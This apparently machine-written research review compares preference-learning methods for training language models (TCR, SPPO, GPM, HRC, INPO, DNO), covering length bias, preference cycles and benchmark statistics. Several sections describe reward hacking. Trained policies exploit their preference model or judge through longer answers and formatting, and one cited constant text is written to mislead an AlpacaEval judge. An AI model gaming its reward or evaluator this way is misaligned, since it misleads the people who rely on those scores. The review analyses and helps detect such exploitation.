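If cycles carry information about what people want, deleting them should make the trained policy worse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues deleted them with TCR, expecting the policy to improve. They trained Qwen3-14B on 1,000 user queries with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several responses to a prompt and rescales their rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The larger Qwen3-32B was the oracle that compared every pair of responses.

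TCR turns these verdicts into rewards in three steps:

1. It puts the responses in an order that contradicts few of the verdicts, using a fast approximate method.
2. It deletes the verdicts that contradict this order, which leaves no cycles.
3. It gives each response a reward equal to its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

Suppose response D beats A, B and C, while A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Before any deletion, wins minus losses are +3 for D and −1 for each of the others. TCR ranks D first and then has to break the cycle among the other three. If it ranks A next, it deletes C's win over A, and the rewards become +3 for D, 0 for A, −1 for B and −2 for C. Training then favours A over C, although the judge preferred C to A and the full set of verdicts gives no reason to rank either above the other.

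When a prompt's verdicts contain no cycle, TCR deletes nothing, and its rewards are equivalent to raw win rates after GRPO's rescaling if a tie counts as half a win. Any real difference between the two methods must therefore come from prompts with a cycle or from how they handle ties.

The table gives the results on version 2.0 of Arena-Hard, as the average and standard deviation of five training runs:

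| What the judge does | How its answers become rewards | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| (untrained model) | – | 49.1 ± 0.5 |
| Scores each response alone | The score | 48.4 ± 0.9 |
| Ranks all responses at once | Position in the ranking | 49.4 ± 1.2 |
| Compares pairs | Raw win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Compares pairs | Elo rating | 52.0 ± 1.1 |
| Compares pairs | HodgeRank | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Compares pairs | TCR | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

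Scoring responses one at a time did 3.2 points worse than raw win rates. Elo and HodgeRank, which also give each response a single score, did at least as well as raw win rates. The gain came from asking the judge to compare responses in pairs, and none of it was lost when those comparisons were reduced to a single ranking.

TCR's lead over raw win rates is 1.3 points. With five runs each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.7, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 2.8 and the p-value is about 0.09. Deleting cycles therefore probably didn't do much harm on this benchmark, though this result alone doesn't establish that TCR is better. The 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank could easily be noise. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.3 points would require about 11 runs per method, and a difference of 0.4 points would require more than 100.

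HodgeRank also gives a hint of how large an accidental difference can be. It chooses the scores whose differences best fit the verdicts by least squares. If the judge compares all $n$ responses with each other, and $Y_{ij}$ is 1 when response $i$ beats response $j$, −1 when it loses and 0 for a tie, the solution is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_j Y_{ij}.$$

HodgeRank also computes wins minus losses, divided by a constant, so after GRPO's rescaling it should give the policy the same rewards as raw win rates. The policy trained with HodgeRank still scored 0.9 points higher. That gap is noise unless the two implementations treat ties differently.

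Liu, Zhang and colleagues found better evidence for TCR in a second set of runs, where they varied the wording of the judge's instructions. TCR beat raw win rates under all four wordings, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. If the runs are independent, the average lead of 1.2 points has a standard error of about 0.3, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The lead was smallest under the wording that produced the fewest cycles, which is consistent with removing cycles being helpful, but four wordings are too few to show a trend.

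Results on other benchmarks and with a second model, Qwen3-8B, are mixed. With Qwen3-8B, TCR's lead on Arena-Hard was only 0.6 points. On the first turn of MT-Bench, TCR beat raw win rates by about half a point out of ten with both models, far more than the variation between runs. Elo ratings and individual scores also beat raw win rates there, so TCR's lead seems to reflect a weakness in raw win rates. On WritingBench, TCR was slightly ahead with one model and level with the other.

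Liu, Zhang and colleagues also compare TCR with a trained scalar reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and report scores of 52.5 against 50.0 on Arena-Hard for Qwen3-8B. The two runs also differ in the source of the preferences and in the optimiser. Cycles can't explain the gap, since neither reward contains any.

Training on raw win rates resembles SPPO, because each response's reward is its average result against other samples from the current policy. The experiment is therefore a reasonable test of whether such a method benefits from cycles in its oracle's judgments, and it showed no benefit. But the judgments came from one language model, whose cycles may be mostly errors. Deleting cycles that many human raters had confirmed could give a different result.

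## How much of the gain comes from longer answers?

Longer answers account for all of GPM's raw win-rate lead over a scalar reward model, but little of SPPO's final lead over DPO. Correcting for length removes 44% of HRC's raw lead over the scalar model in one setting and 97% in another.

If a judge always picks the longer of two answers, its preferences are transitive, and a scalar reward can represent them. So any part of a gain that comes from longer answers doesn't come from handling cyclic preferences.

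### Why length can pass for quality

Longer answers are often better because they have room for another example, step or caveat. A rater in a hurry can do fairly well by picking the longer one, and a preference model trained on such choices can learn the same shortcut. The policy then wins by writing more, whether or not the extra words help. In the next round its candidates are longer, and the longest may win again. When Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SPPO, the average answer grew by 11%, 9% and 7% in successive rounds, or 29% in total.

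The judge in the final evaluation often has the same bias. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that language model judges tend to favour longer outputs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, their 7B model won 31.0% of its comparisons with the fixed opponent, while GPT-4's June 2023 version won 15.8%. After the correction for length, GPT-4 was ahead, by 30.2% to 28.5%.

Training without a game-theoretic objective can lengthen answers too. One baseline in the same study, a version of Llama 2 70B, judges its own answers and trains on them with DPO. Between the first and third rounds, its average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, and its raw win rate rose from 9.9% to 20.4%. So length can explain a game-theoretic method's advantage over DPO or a scalar reward only if the game-theoretic method lengthened answers more.

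The preference model isn't always the main cause of longer answers. Wu and colleagues also used PairRM, their preference model, to select the best of 16 answers to each prompt. If PairRM strongly favoured length, the selected answers should be clearly longer than the policy's ordinary answers. They were 9% shorter for the Mistral model before SPPO training and 0.5% to 2.5% longer for the SPPO policies. This is a rough test, since the 16 candidates may have been sampled with different settings from the ordinary answers, but it suggests that PairRM's bias toward length is weak among answers from the same policy.

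The loss function made a large difference to answer length. With PairRM as the oracle and Mistral-7B as the starting model, answers averaged 2,163 characters after three rounds of SPPO, 2,189 after DPO and 2,760 after IPO. The final IPO policy beat the final SPPO policy with PairRM as the judge, but SPPO did much better with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Wu and colleagues think IPO exploited a length bias in PairRM.

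### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues introduced the length-controlled win rate for AlpacaEval in 2024. It comes from a logistic regression on the judge's verdicts. For a given model and the fixed opponent, the log-odds that the model wins on prompt $x$ are

$$q + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta(x)}{s}\right) + d(x).$$

Here $q$ is the model's overall strength relative to the opponent, $\Delta(x)$ is how much longer its answer is than the opponent's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $d(x)$ adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt. The coefficient $\phi$ measures how much length affects the verdict. Because $\tanh$ levels off, further length has little effect once an answer is much longer than the opponent's.

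The length-controlled rate is the average predicted chance of a win across all prompts, with the length term set to zero. Suppose a model would win 40% of the time at equal length, and $\phi$ is 1. On a prompt where its answer is one standard deviation longer, the length term adds 0.76 to the log-odds, which raises its chance of winning to 59%. Setting the term to zero brings the predicted chance back to 40%.

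Correcting for length can also raise a score. The untrained Mistral model wrote short answers, averaging 1,676 characters, and the correction raised its win rate from 14.7% to 17.1%. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, the raw and corrected rates are almost equal when answers average about 1,960 characters, and the raw rate is higher when answers are longer than that.

The regression adjusts for length in characters but not for formatting. Huang and colleagues give an example in which a user asks what gremolata is. The untrained model's answer is about 170 words long and wrongly attributes the condiment to the Veneto region of Italy. After three rounds of training, the answer correctly names Lombardy, but it is also about 230 words long, puts the ingredients in bold and adds a closing summary. A judge might prefer the new answer because of the correction, the layout or the length.

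The regression can also correct too much. If an answer is longer because it contains a fact the user needs, the regression may treat some of that fact's benefit as length bias. It estimates the effect of length from differences between prompts, so there is little variation to estimate it from when a policy lengthens all its answers by a similar amount.

A high length-controlled win rate is therefore weak evidence of general ability. The best INPO policy, an 8B model, scored 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 after the length correction, ahead of Claude 3 Opus at 40.5%. On Arena-Hard, it won 37.8% of comparisons and Claude 3 Opus won 60.4%. Arena-Hard has more technical prompts, which may explain much of the reversal, but formatting and other features that influence the judge could also have raised INPO's score on AlpacaEval.

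### Gains before and after the correction

The next table shows how much each policy gained over three rounds, in percentage points. Wu and colleagues used PairRM. Zhang and colleagues compared GPM with a scalar model on Llama-3-8B, and their rows are averages over four settings (two sizes of preference model, each with SPPO and GPO). Huang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, and 2B and 8B refer to the sizes of their preference models.

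| Starting model | Training | Average length, before and after | Raw gain | Length-controlled gain | Change in the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | DPO, PairRM | 1,676 → 2,189 | 8.7 | 5.2 | −40% |
| Mistral-7B | IPO, PairRM | 1,676 → 2,760 | 7.8 | 3.0 | −62% |
| Mistral-7B | SPPO, PairRM | 1,676 → 2,163 | 16.3 | 11.4 | −30% |
| Llama-3-8B | SPPO, PairRM | 1,899 → 2,066 | 17.3 | 15.9 | −8% |
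| Llama-3-8B | Scalar | 1,959 → 2,051 | 18.1 | 18.2 | +1% |
| Llama-3-8B | GPM | 1,959 → 2,679 | 20.9 | 15.0 | −28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SPPO, scalar 2B | 2,106 → 2,049 | 6.5 | 7.0 | +7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SPPO, GPM 2B | 2,106 → 2,168 | 7.9 | 7.1 | −10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SPPO, HRC 2B | 2,106 → 2,191 | 11.7 | 9.9 | −16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC 2B with schedule | 2,106 → 2,111 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SPPO, scalar 8B | 2,106 → 2,165 | 8.7 | 7.4 | −15% |
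| Llama-3.1-8B | SPPO, GPM 8B | 2,106 → 2,210 | 10.1 | 8.0 | −21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SPPO, HRC 8B | 2,106 → 2,245 | 11.0 | 7.5 | −32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC 8B with schedule | 2,106 → 2,171 | 9.5 | 8.8 | −8% |

Lengths are in characters. (The GPM and HRC papers label them as tokens, but the GPM paper's figure for untrained Llama-3-8B is close to the character count from Wu and colleagues.)

Most of the improvement remains after correcting for length in every run except IPO's. The gains shrink partly because the correction raises the untrained model's score. SPPO's gain with Mistral-7B fell by 4.9 points, 2.4 because the untrained model's score rose and 2.5 because the trained policy's score fell.

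INPO isn't in the table because Zhang, Yu and colleagues report only length-controlled rates on AlpacaEval, without raw rates or lengths.

### GPM's lead disappears

The clearest case of length producing an apparent advantage is GPM. Averaged over the four settings, the GPM policies compared with the scalar policies as follows:

| Round | Extra length of GPM answers | GPM's raw lead | GPM's length-controlled lead |
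|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 140 characters | +2.9 points | +0.3 points |
| 2 | about 230 characters | +2.8 points | −1.6 points |
| 3 | about 630 characters | +2.8 points | −3.2 points |

GPM's raw lead stayed the same while its answers kept getting longer relative to the scalar policies'. After correction for length, GPM was level with them in the first round and behind in the next two. Zhang and colleagues emphasise the raw win rates, but these are not good evidence that GPM's ability to represent cycles helped.

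The most extreme run used GPO with the larger GPM. In its last round, the average answer grew from 2,115 to 3,249 characters, but the raw win rate fell from 42.8% to 41.5%. By then, extra length was no longer enough to raise the win rate, even without a correction for length.

Huang and colleagues say that their preliminary experiments and earlier work indicate that training with GPM tends to produce longer responses. The effect was much smaller in their main experiments, where policies trained with GPM gave answers only 45 to 119 characters longer than the scalar policies did. Training with an oracle that can represent cycles doesn't always lengthen answers much. Three rounds of SPPO with PairRM, which can also represent cycles, added only 167 characters to Llama-3-8B's answers.

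### HRC's lead depends on the schedule

When Huang and colleagues used HRC with ordinary SPPO, much of its advantage over the scalar model came from longer answers. Correcting for length cut HRC's lead from 5.2 points to 2.9 with the smaller preference models and from 2.3 to 0.1 with the larger ones.

Length doesn't explain the advantage of HRC with the training schedule. Correcting for length changed its lead from 5.2 points to 4.7 with the smaller models, and from 0.8 to 1.3 with the larger ones. Huang and colleagues conclude that this version improved by giving better answers instead of longer ones, and contrast it with GPM, whose answers reached 2,168 characters in the run with the smaller preference model. But HRC without the schedule reached 2,191 characters in the same experiment, so their criticism of GPM also applies to that version of their own model.

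The recommended schedule reduces the weight of HRC's cyclic term, but tests of other schedules don't support the idea that this term makes answers longer. Ordinary SPPO with the larger HRC produced answers averaging 2,245 characters. With $\lambda = -2$, which gave the cyclic term two to three times its normal weight, the average was 2,170 characters, almost the same as with the recommended schedule. These are single runs and the lengths differ by only a few percent, so it's hard to say what caused the differences.

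### SPPO and INPO keep their leads over DPO

The comparison with DPO is more favourable to SPPO, the game-theoretic method. The next table shows the results after each of three rounds with Mistral-7B, including those for a second version of SPPO that estimates win rates from two samples instead of five.

| Training | Average length | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,723 / 2,028 / 2,189 | 20.4 / 24.5 / 23.4% | 23.8 / 24.2 / 22.3% |
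| SPPO, five samples | 1,855 / 2,019 / 2,163 | 23.5 / 27.6 / 31.0% | 24.8 / 26.9 / 28.5% |
| SPPO, two samples | 1,948 / 1,999 / 1,961 | 23.5 / 27.2 / 28.2% | 23.9 / 26.9 / 28.3% |

After one round, standard SPPO's answers were 132 characters longer than DPO's, and correcting for length cut its lead from 3.1 points to 1.0. After three rounds, its answers were slightly shorter than DPO's on average, and its lead was 7.6 points before the correction and 6.2 after. The correction can still shrink the lead in this case because the regression estimates a separate length effect for each model and uses the length differences on individual prompts. Length may therefore explain most of SPPO's lead after one round, but not after three.

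Wu and colleagues overstate how much better SPPO controls length. They compare SPPO's answer length of 2,163 characters with 2,736 for DPO, but the DPO figure comes from a model released by Snorkel. Their own DPO run, with settings matched to SPPO's, ended at 2,189. The two implementations of iterative DPO used the same starting model, prompts and preference model, yet they differed by 547 characters, compared with 26 between the matched SPPO and DPO runs.

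Length alone can't explain INPO's lead over iterative DPO on AlpacaEval, at least to the extent that the benchmark's length correction works. When both methods used the same pairwise preference model, INPO led by 14.1 points on the length-controlled win rate. Its 8.2-point lead on Arena-Hard isn't corrected for length, so longer answers could account for part of it.

Tests with fixed answers provide another check because a judge's bias toward length can't affect the scores. Zhang, Yu and colleagues report average scores on six academic benchmarks of 55.5% for the model before this training, 58.8% after iterative DPO and 60.0% after INPO. INPO scored about four points higher than DPO on following explicit instructions and on avoiding common falsehoods, but slightly lower on mathematics word problems and graduate-level science questions. So INPO seems to have some advantage that doesn't depend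 on a judge, though these tests measure only part of what makes an answer good.

### What limits length during training

None of the losses used by SPPO, GPO or INPO contains a term for length. INPO penalizes divergence from the reference policy, which may indirectly limit how much longer answers get. Using fewer samples to estimate win rates in SPPO may have the same effect.

In both versions of SPPO in the table, PairRM compares five answers and selects a winner and a loser for training. The standard version then estimates each one's win rate against all five answers. The other version uses only the two selected answers, so the winner's estimated win rate is

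$$\hat P(y_w) = \frac{\tfrac12 + P(y_w \succ y_l)}{2}.$$

After three rounds, the two-sample policy's answers were 202 characters shorter than those of the policy that used more comparisons. Its raw win rate was 2.8 points lower, but its length-controlled win rate was only 0.3 points lower. Most of the apparent benefit of using more comparisons therefore came from longer answers.

This result is also evidence about cycles. In the two-sample version, comparisons with the other three answers help select the winner and loser but don't affect how far training raises or lowers their probabilities. If those comparisons contained useful information about cycles, leaving them out of the update would probably have caused a larger loss. However, the evidence comes from only one run of each version, and the two-sample policy gave longer answers after the first round.

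A more direct way to control length would be to train the scalar and game-theoretic policies only on pairs of answers with similar lengths. Neither policy could then learn from the pairs that longer answers win. If the two policies' answers stayed equally long, one could compare their raw win rates without a regression to remove the effect of length.

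## Do the trained policies exploit the preference model or the judge?

At least one policy exploited the preference model. Trained with IPO, it beat a rival policy according to the preference model both had trained on, but lost to that rival according to a separate judge. Policies from game-theoretic methods show weaker signs of the same problem. The available experiments don't show whether pairwise preference models are easier to exploit than scalar reward models. Most of the published scores come from OpenAI models used as judges, and sometimes the same model supplied the training signal.

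### How one wrong verdict becomes the equilibrium

No policy beats the Nash policy more than half the time, but this guarantee holds only under the oracle's preferences. If the oracle wrongly prefers one kind of answer to everything else, the Nash policy gives that kind of answer every time. A stronger opponent can't expose the mistake, because the same oracle judges every comparison.

A single wrong verdict from the oracle can make the Nash policy choose an answer that people like less than another. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, A to X 60% of the time and X to B 55% of the time, which makes A the Condorcet winner. The oracle gets two of these right but gives X a 55% chance of beating A. According to the oracle, X now beats both rivals, so the Nash policy always answers X, even though people prefer A to X 60% of the time. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1 and a uniform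 reference policy barely helps. The policy then answers X 48%, A 38% and B 14% of the time, and people still prefer A to its answer about 58% of the time.

A scalar reward model fitted to the same faulty probabilities would rank A first, because A's large win over B makes up for the error. But a different error misleads the scalar model and leaves the Nash policy alone. The table assumes that the fit weights all pairs equally:

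| Oracle's error | A over B | A over X | X over B | Nash policy answers | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of X | Scalar model ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 55% | A | 65% | 47.5% | A |
| Wrong winner between A and X | 70% | 45% | 55% | X | 57.5% | 55% | A |
| Exaggerated win of X over B | 70% | 60% | 95% | A | 65% | 67.5% | X |

Errors about which response wins hurt the Nash policy, while errors about the size of the win hurt the scalar reward. The safer method therefore depends on which errors real oracles make.

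### Reasons to expect pairwise training to resist exploitation

Models like PairRM read two answers together, so when the answers give different dates, they can use the discrepancy to work out which is right. GPM and HRC lack this advantage because they read each response separately and have to detect a wrong date without the other answer for comparison.

Win probabilities also have a ceiling. The Nash policy with a KL penalty of weight $\tau$ satisfies

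$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau}.$$

Since $P$ lies between 0 and 1, a weight of 0.1 can raise the odds of one answer over another by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A kind of answer that the reference policy gives once in a million times could reach a share of about 2% at most, however badly the oracle overrates it. A scalar reward has no such limit. With the same weight, a score that is too high by 3 multiplies the odds by $e^{30}$, roughly ten trillion. (Developers can clip the scores, as Huang and colleagues do in HRC.)

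This protection needs a fixed reference policy and a substantial penalty. SPPO measures movement from the latest policy, so the factor can compound from round to round. Huang and colleagues also ran SPPO with $\beta = 0.001$, which makes the upper limit for a single round $e^{1000}$. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps limit how far such a policy moves.

Another argument is that the opponent improves too. Suppose the oracle prefers answers that open with a compliment. Once the policy always opens with one, both answers in every pair have it, so the oracle's choice depends on something else. This argument holds for tricks that an answer either uses or doesn't. But if more of something always beats less of it, as can happen with length, the policy can keep adding it. And once both answers contain the compliment, training doesn't favor dropping it unless the oracle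 prefers answers without one.

A scalar reward gets the same benefit when training compares several responses to one prompt, as GRPO does. GRPO subtracts the responses' average reward, which cancels any bonus they all share. So the benefit of an improving opponent is not specific to pairwise oracles.

### Reasons to expect the opposite

A pairwise model has more opportunities for error than a scalar model, because for 64 responses it has to predict 2,016 probabilities rather than 64 scores.

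Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, work out how much such errors can cost. They study methods that leave the model untrained and choose among its sampled responses instead. Their analysis uses two quantities. The oracle's error $\varepsilon$ is the root mean square difference between its win probabilities and the true ones, over pairs of responses from the reference policy. The coverage of a policy is

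$$C_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

which equals 1 for the reference policy and grows as a policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The largest possible coverage, $C_{\max}$, is one divided by the reference probability of the rarest response.

They measure loss by the duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the best opponent's win rate exceeds one half. Their two methods guarantee gaps of at most $3\varepsilon C_{\max}$ and $5\varepsilon C_{\max}$. They also prove that, when the oracle's error is small enough, every method has a gap of at least $\varepsilon C_{\max}/(2\sqrt{2})$ on some problem.

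The proof that no method can do better resembles the example with X. The oracle gives one response, $y_1$, a narrow win over each of the others, which tie among themselves. This oracle is possible both in a world where $y_1$ beats $y_2$ by more than the oracle's probability indicates and in a world where $y_2$ narrowly beats $y_1$. Because the oracle gives the same probabilities in both worlds, any choice between $y_1$ and $y_2$ is a mistake in one of them. The proof doesn't assume the model is left untrained, so it also applies to training against a fixed oracle without new human judgments.

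For scalar rewards, Hosseini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which the best achievable loss grows only with the square root of coverage. A short calculation suggests why games are worse. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the oracle's error about a contest between two policies satisfies

$$\big|\hat P(\pi \succ \pi') - P(\pi \succ \pi')\big| \le \varepsilon \sqrt{C_\pi\, C_{\pi'}}.$$

In the game, both players can move away from the reference policy, and the possible error grows with the coverage of each. The error in a single policy's average reward grows only with $\sqrt{C_\pi}$. If both players have a coverage of 100, the oracle's error can grow by a factor of 100 in the game, compared with a factor of 10 for the scalar reward.

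Hosseini and colleagues conclude that choosing responses well is fundamentally harder under general preferences than under a scalar reward. That is right for the worst case, but the comparison favors scalar rewards because it assumes that a true scalar reward exists. If people's preferences contain cycles, a scalar model has errors that no amount of data can remove. The bounds are also too loose to predict much about language models. With an error of 0.05 and a rarest response that appears once in a hundred samples, the smaller upper bound on the duality gap is 15, although the gap can't exceed 1.

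### Win rates under the training oracle and under other judges

The most direct test is to track a policy's win rate under both its training oracle and a separate judge. If the win rate keeps rising under the oracle but falls under the judge, the policy is exploiting the oracle.

The IPO policy from the previous section is the clearest case of a policy exploiting the preference model. PairRM preferred it to the SPPO policy, but the IPO policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 23.8% after the first round to 21.1% and then 20.1%. Both policies used the same pairwise oracle, so the loss function must have affected how much they exploited it.

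SPPO itself may not be immune. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, followed SPPO policies across three benchmarks:

| Starting model | Benchmark | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 31.7% | 35.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Arena-Hard | 31.0% | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | MT-Bench | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
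| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 18.7% | 20.4% | 23.3% |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 7.21 | 7.49 | 7.59 |

The paper overstates the Llama policy's decline on Arena-Hard by calling it a severe collapse. The policy lost 1.2 points on a benchmark of 500 prompts, where the standard error of a single 30% win rate is about 2 points. Its seven-point gain on AlpacaEval over the same rounds, with no gain on Arena-Hard, is stronger evidence of exploitation. However, the Mistral policy trained on the same oracle and improved on all three benchmarks.

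### PairRM's confidence about similar answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to PairRM. They used a separate model to measure how similar two answers are in meaning, and found that PairRM can give one answer a very high probability of being better even when the similarity is above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under SPPO's loss, a spurious win rate of 95% initially has nine times as much influence on the policy as a justified 55%.

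Their remedy, S-SPPO, shrinks an answer's estimated win rate toward 50% when the winner and loser are similar:

$$\hat P_{\text{new}} = \tfrac12 + (1 - S)\big(\hat P - \tfrac12\big),$$

where $S$ is the similarity. An estimate of 90% becomes 52% when $S$ is 0.95. A second component pushes the policy's internal representations of the two answers apart. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the Llama policy's final length-controlled win rate rose from 44.8% with ordinary SPPO to 46.2% with the shrinking alone and 47.5% with both changes. The policy trained with both also improved on Arena-Hard in every round, from 30.0% to 31.5%.

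This is some evidence that SPPO had been learning from PairRM's mistakes, but there are other explanations. Two answers can be almost identical except for the dose of a drug, and a confident preference between them would then be correct. The formula also shrinks the estimate whenever $S$ is above zero, so the policy may have improved because it took smaller steps. A run that shrank every estimate by the same factor would help separate these explanations.

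### Pairwise and scalar oracles in similar tests

The SPPO runs by Huang and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison. Between the first and third rounds, their GPM policies improved on AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard but got worse on MT-Bench's two-turn conversations, where the untrained model scored 8.07.

| Oracle | Smaller oracle, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 | Larger oracle, rounds 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|
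| Scalar | 8.00 / 7.98 / 8.08 | 8.25 / 8.16 / 7.99 |
| GPM | 8.21 / 7.98 / 7.70 | 7.90 / 8.36 / 7.55 |
| HRC | 8.21 / 8.18 / 8.11 | 7.78 / 8.42 / 8.21 |

The GPM policies' first-turn grades also fell, by 0.6 and 0.5 points, so trouble with follow-up questions can't be the whole explanation. Exploitation could produce this pattern, but so could chance, since the policy trained with the larger HRC gained 0.64 points between its first two rounds. Like GPM, HRC can represent cycles, yet neither of its policies ended far below its first-round score. Testing for exploitation also requires each policy's win rate under its own training oracle, which the benchmark tables don't give.

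Hosseini and colleagues compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with a pairwise preference model, without training a policy. They fitted both from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, on the same human preference data. For each test prompt, a Llama model wrote 128 candidates. One method picked the candidate with the highest reward, and the other computed the Nash mixture under the pairwise model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has no obvious connection to the reward model or the pairwise model, then compared the chosen response with one that people had preferred. Counting a draw as half a win, the pairwise model's choices won 68% of comparisons, the reward model's 64% and random candidates 47%.

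If pairwise models were much easier to exploit, the pairwise oracle should have done worse. But the main experiments used only 100 prompts per dataset, so a 4-point gap could easily be chance. Choosing the best of 128 candidates is also mild optimisation. It moves the policy by a KL divergence of at most $\ln 128 - 127/128 \approx 3.9$, whereas several rounds of training can move it much further.

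They also used a single pairwise oracle to select from 64 candidates in two ways, taking either the Nash mixture or the candidate with the highest average win rate. The Nash mixture scored higher on summaries (73.5% vs. 72.5%), general requests (68.8% vs. 67.9%) and instructions (48.8% vs. 45.7%), so computing the equilibrium did not visibly hurt the results. In 74% of the candidate sets they checked, the response with the highest average win rate also beat every other candidate, and the two methods chose the same response.

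One of their baselines, a very small Qwen3 model trained with Nash-MD, tests game-theoretic training itself. With DeepSeek as the judge, training raised the model's score from 34.2% to 41.5%. Wins rose only from 13% to 14%, while draws, where the judge changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places, rose from 42% to 55%. The model therefore improved even under an unrelated judge, but mostly by turning losses into draws.

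### When the teacher is also the judge

Tsai and colleagues used GPT-4o as the teacher and judge for their DNO policies and as one of two opponents in the evaluation. A policy could have scored well by learning to sound like GPT-4o.

This problem is called preference leakage. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Li and colleagues measured how much a judge favours models trained on data from a model related to the judge. The average leakage score was about 24% when the same model generated the data and judged the results, and about 3% to 9% when the two models only belonged to the same family. Those figures come from other experiments, so one can't subtract them from DNO's gains.

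The runs with open-weight annotators give a rough idea of GPT-4o's influence. Llama 3.1 70B rated the candidates for the Llama policy and Mistral Large those for the Mistral policy, while GPT-4o remained the judge. The table gives length-controlled win rates after three rounds:

| Policy | Opponent | Before training | GPT-4o as annotator | Open-weight annotator | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
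| Llama | GPT-4o | 31.7% | 45.3% | 40.1% | 62% |
| Llama | Older GPT-4 | 49.6% | 70.2% | 58.9% | 45% |
| Mistral | GPT-4o | 6.8% | 18.4% | 16.3% | 82% |
| Mistral | Older GPT-4 | 18.4% | 38.2% | 38.7% | 103% |

Much of the gain evidently doesn't depend on ratings from GPT-4o. Without the length correction, the Llama policy kept 94% of its gain against GPT-4o. The part that disappeared need not reflect favouritism, because GPT-4o may also be a more accurate annotator. However, swapping the annotator is only a partial control. Tsai and colleagues have no record of which model wrote the teacher's responses in the open-weight runs, so GPT-4o may still have supplied them.

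GPT-4o also judged the Llama policy more favorably when rating answers during training than when comparing them on AlpacaEval. After two rounds, it gave the policy's answers an average of 4.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and its own answers 4.3. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge, the same policy won only 45% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, or 42% after the length correction. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the prompts differed and the rating query always listed GPT-4o's answer last. But they show why a rising score on the training rubric is poor evidence that a policy is better than its teacher model.

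### The constant answer

A separate judge can also be exploited. Tsai and colleagues cite Zheng and colleagues (2025), who built a "model" that answers every request with the same text, written to mislead the judge. It reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, about twice the score of the best INPO policy.

This text is the real counterpart of X in the worked example. If the judge that wrongly favored it were the training oracle, and the text beat every other response more than half the time, the unpenalized Nash policy would return it for every prompt.

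Ordinary training is unlikely to find such a text, because the policy can learn only from responses that it or a teacher produces, and the reference policy would almost never write this one. The result therefore isn't evidence that DNO or SPPO policies cheat, but it shows that a high win rate on this benchmark, even after the length correction, doesn't guarantee useful answers. A policy can much more easily find milder tricks, such as a confident tone or neat formatting.

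### Who checked the gains

The table shows which models supplied the preferences and which judged the results in these experiments:

| Experiment | Training oracle | Judge | Check by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO, Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | None |
| DNO with open-weight annotators, Tsai and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B or Mistral Large | GPT-4o | None |
| S-SPPO, Chen, Zhu and colleagues | PairRM | GPT-4 models | None reported |
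| SPPO with scalar, GPM and HRC oracles, Huang and colleagues | Their own preference models | Several GPT models | One person, 500 pairs |
| Nash-MD, Hosseini and colleagues | A Llama-based preference model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | None reported |

Huang and colleagues did the most checking, repeating the AlpacaEval evaluation for the larger preference models with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini as judges. HRC with the training schedule led the scalar model by 1.3 points with the original judge, GPT-4o-mini, and by 0.9 and 3.1 points with the other two. The methods ranked in the same order each time, but all three judges come from OpenAI and may favor the same kinds of responses.

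Their human annotator agreed with GPT-4o-mini on 88% of the 500 pairs. GPT-4o-mini chose the response labelled "positive" in 279 pairs and the human did so in 273, a difference of 1.2 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.8 to 4.2. Despite the high agreement, these data are consistent with a bias in the judge as large as HRC's whole lead of 1.3 points.

The check also doesn't report separate human win rates for the scalar and HRC policies. In a better test, people would compare the two policies' answers directly. That test would need more than the 500 pairs used in this check to reliably confirm a 55% win rate for HRC.
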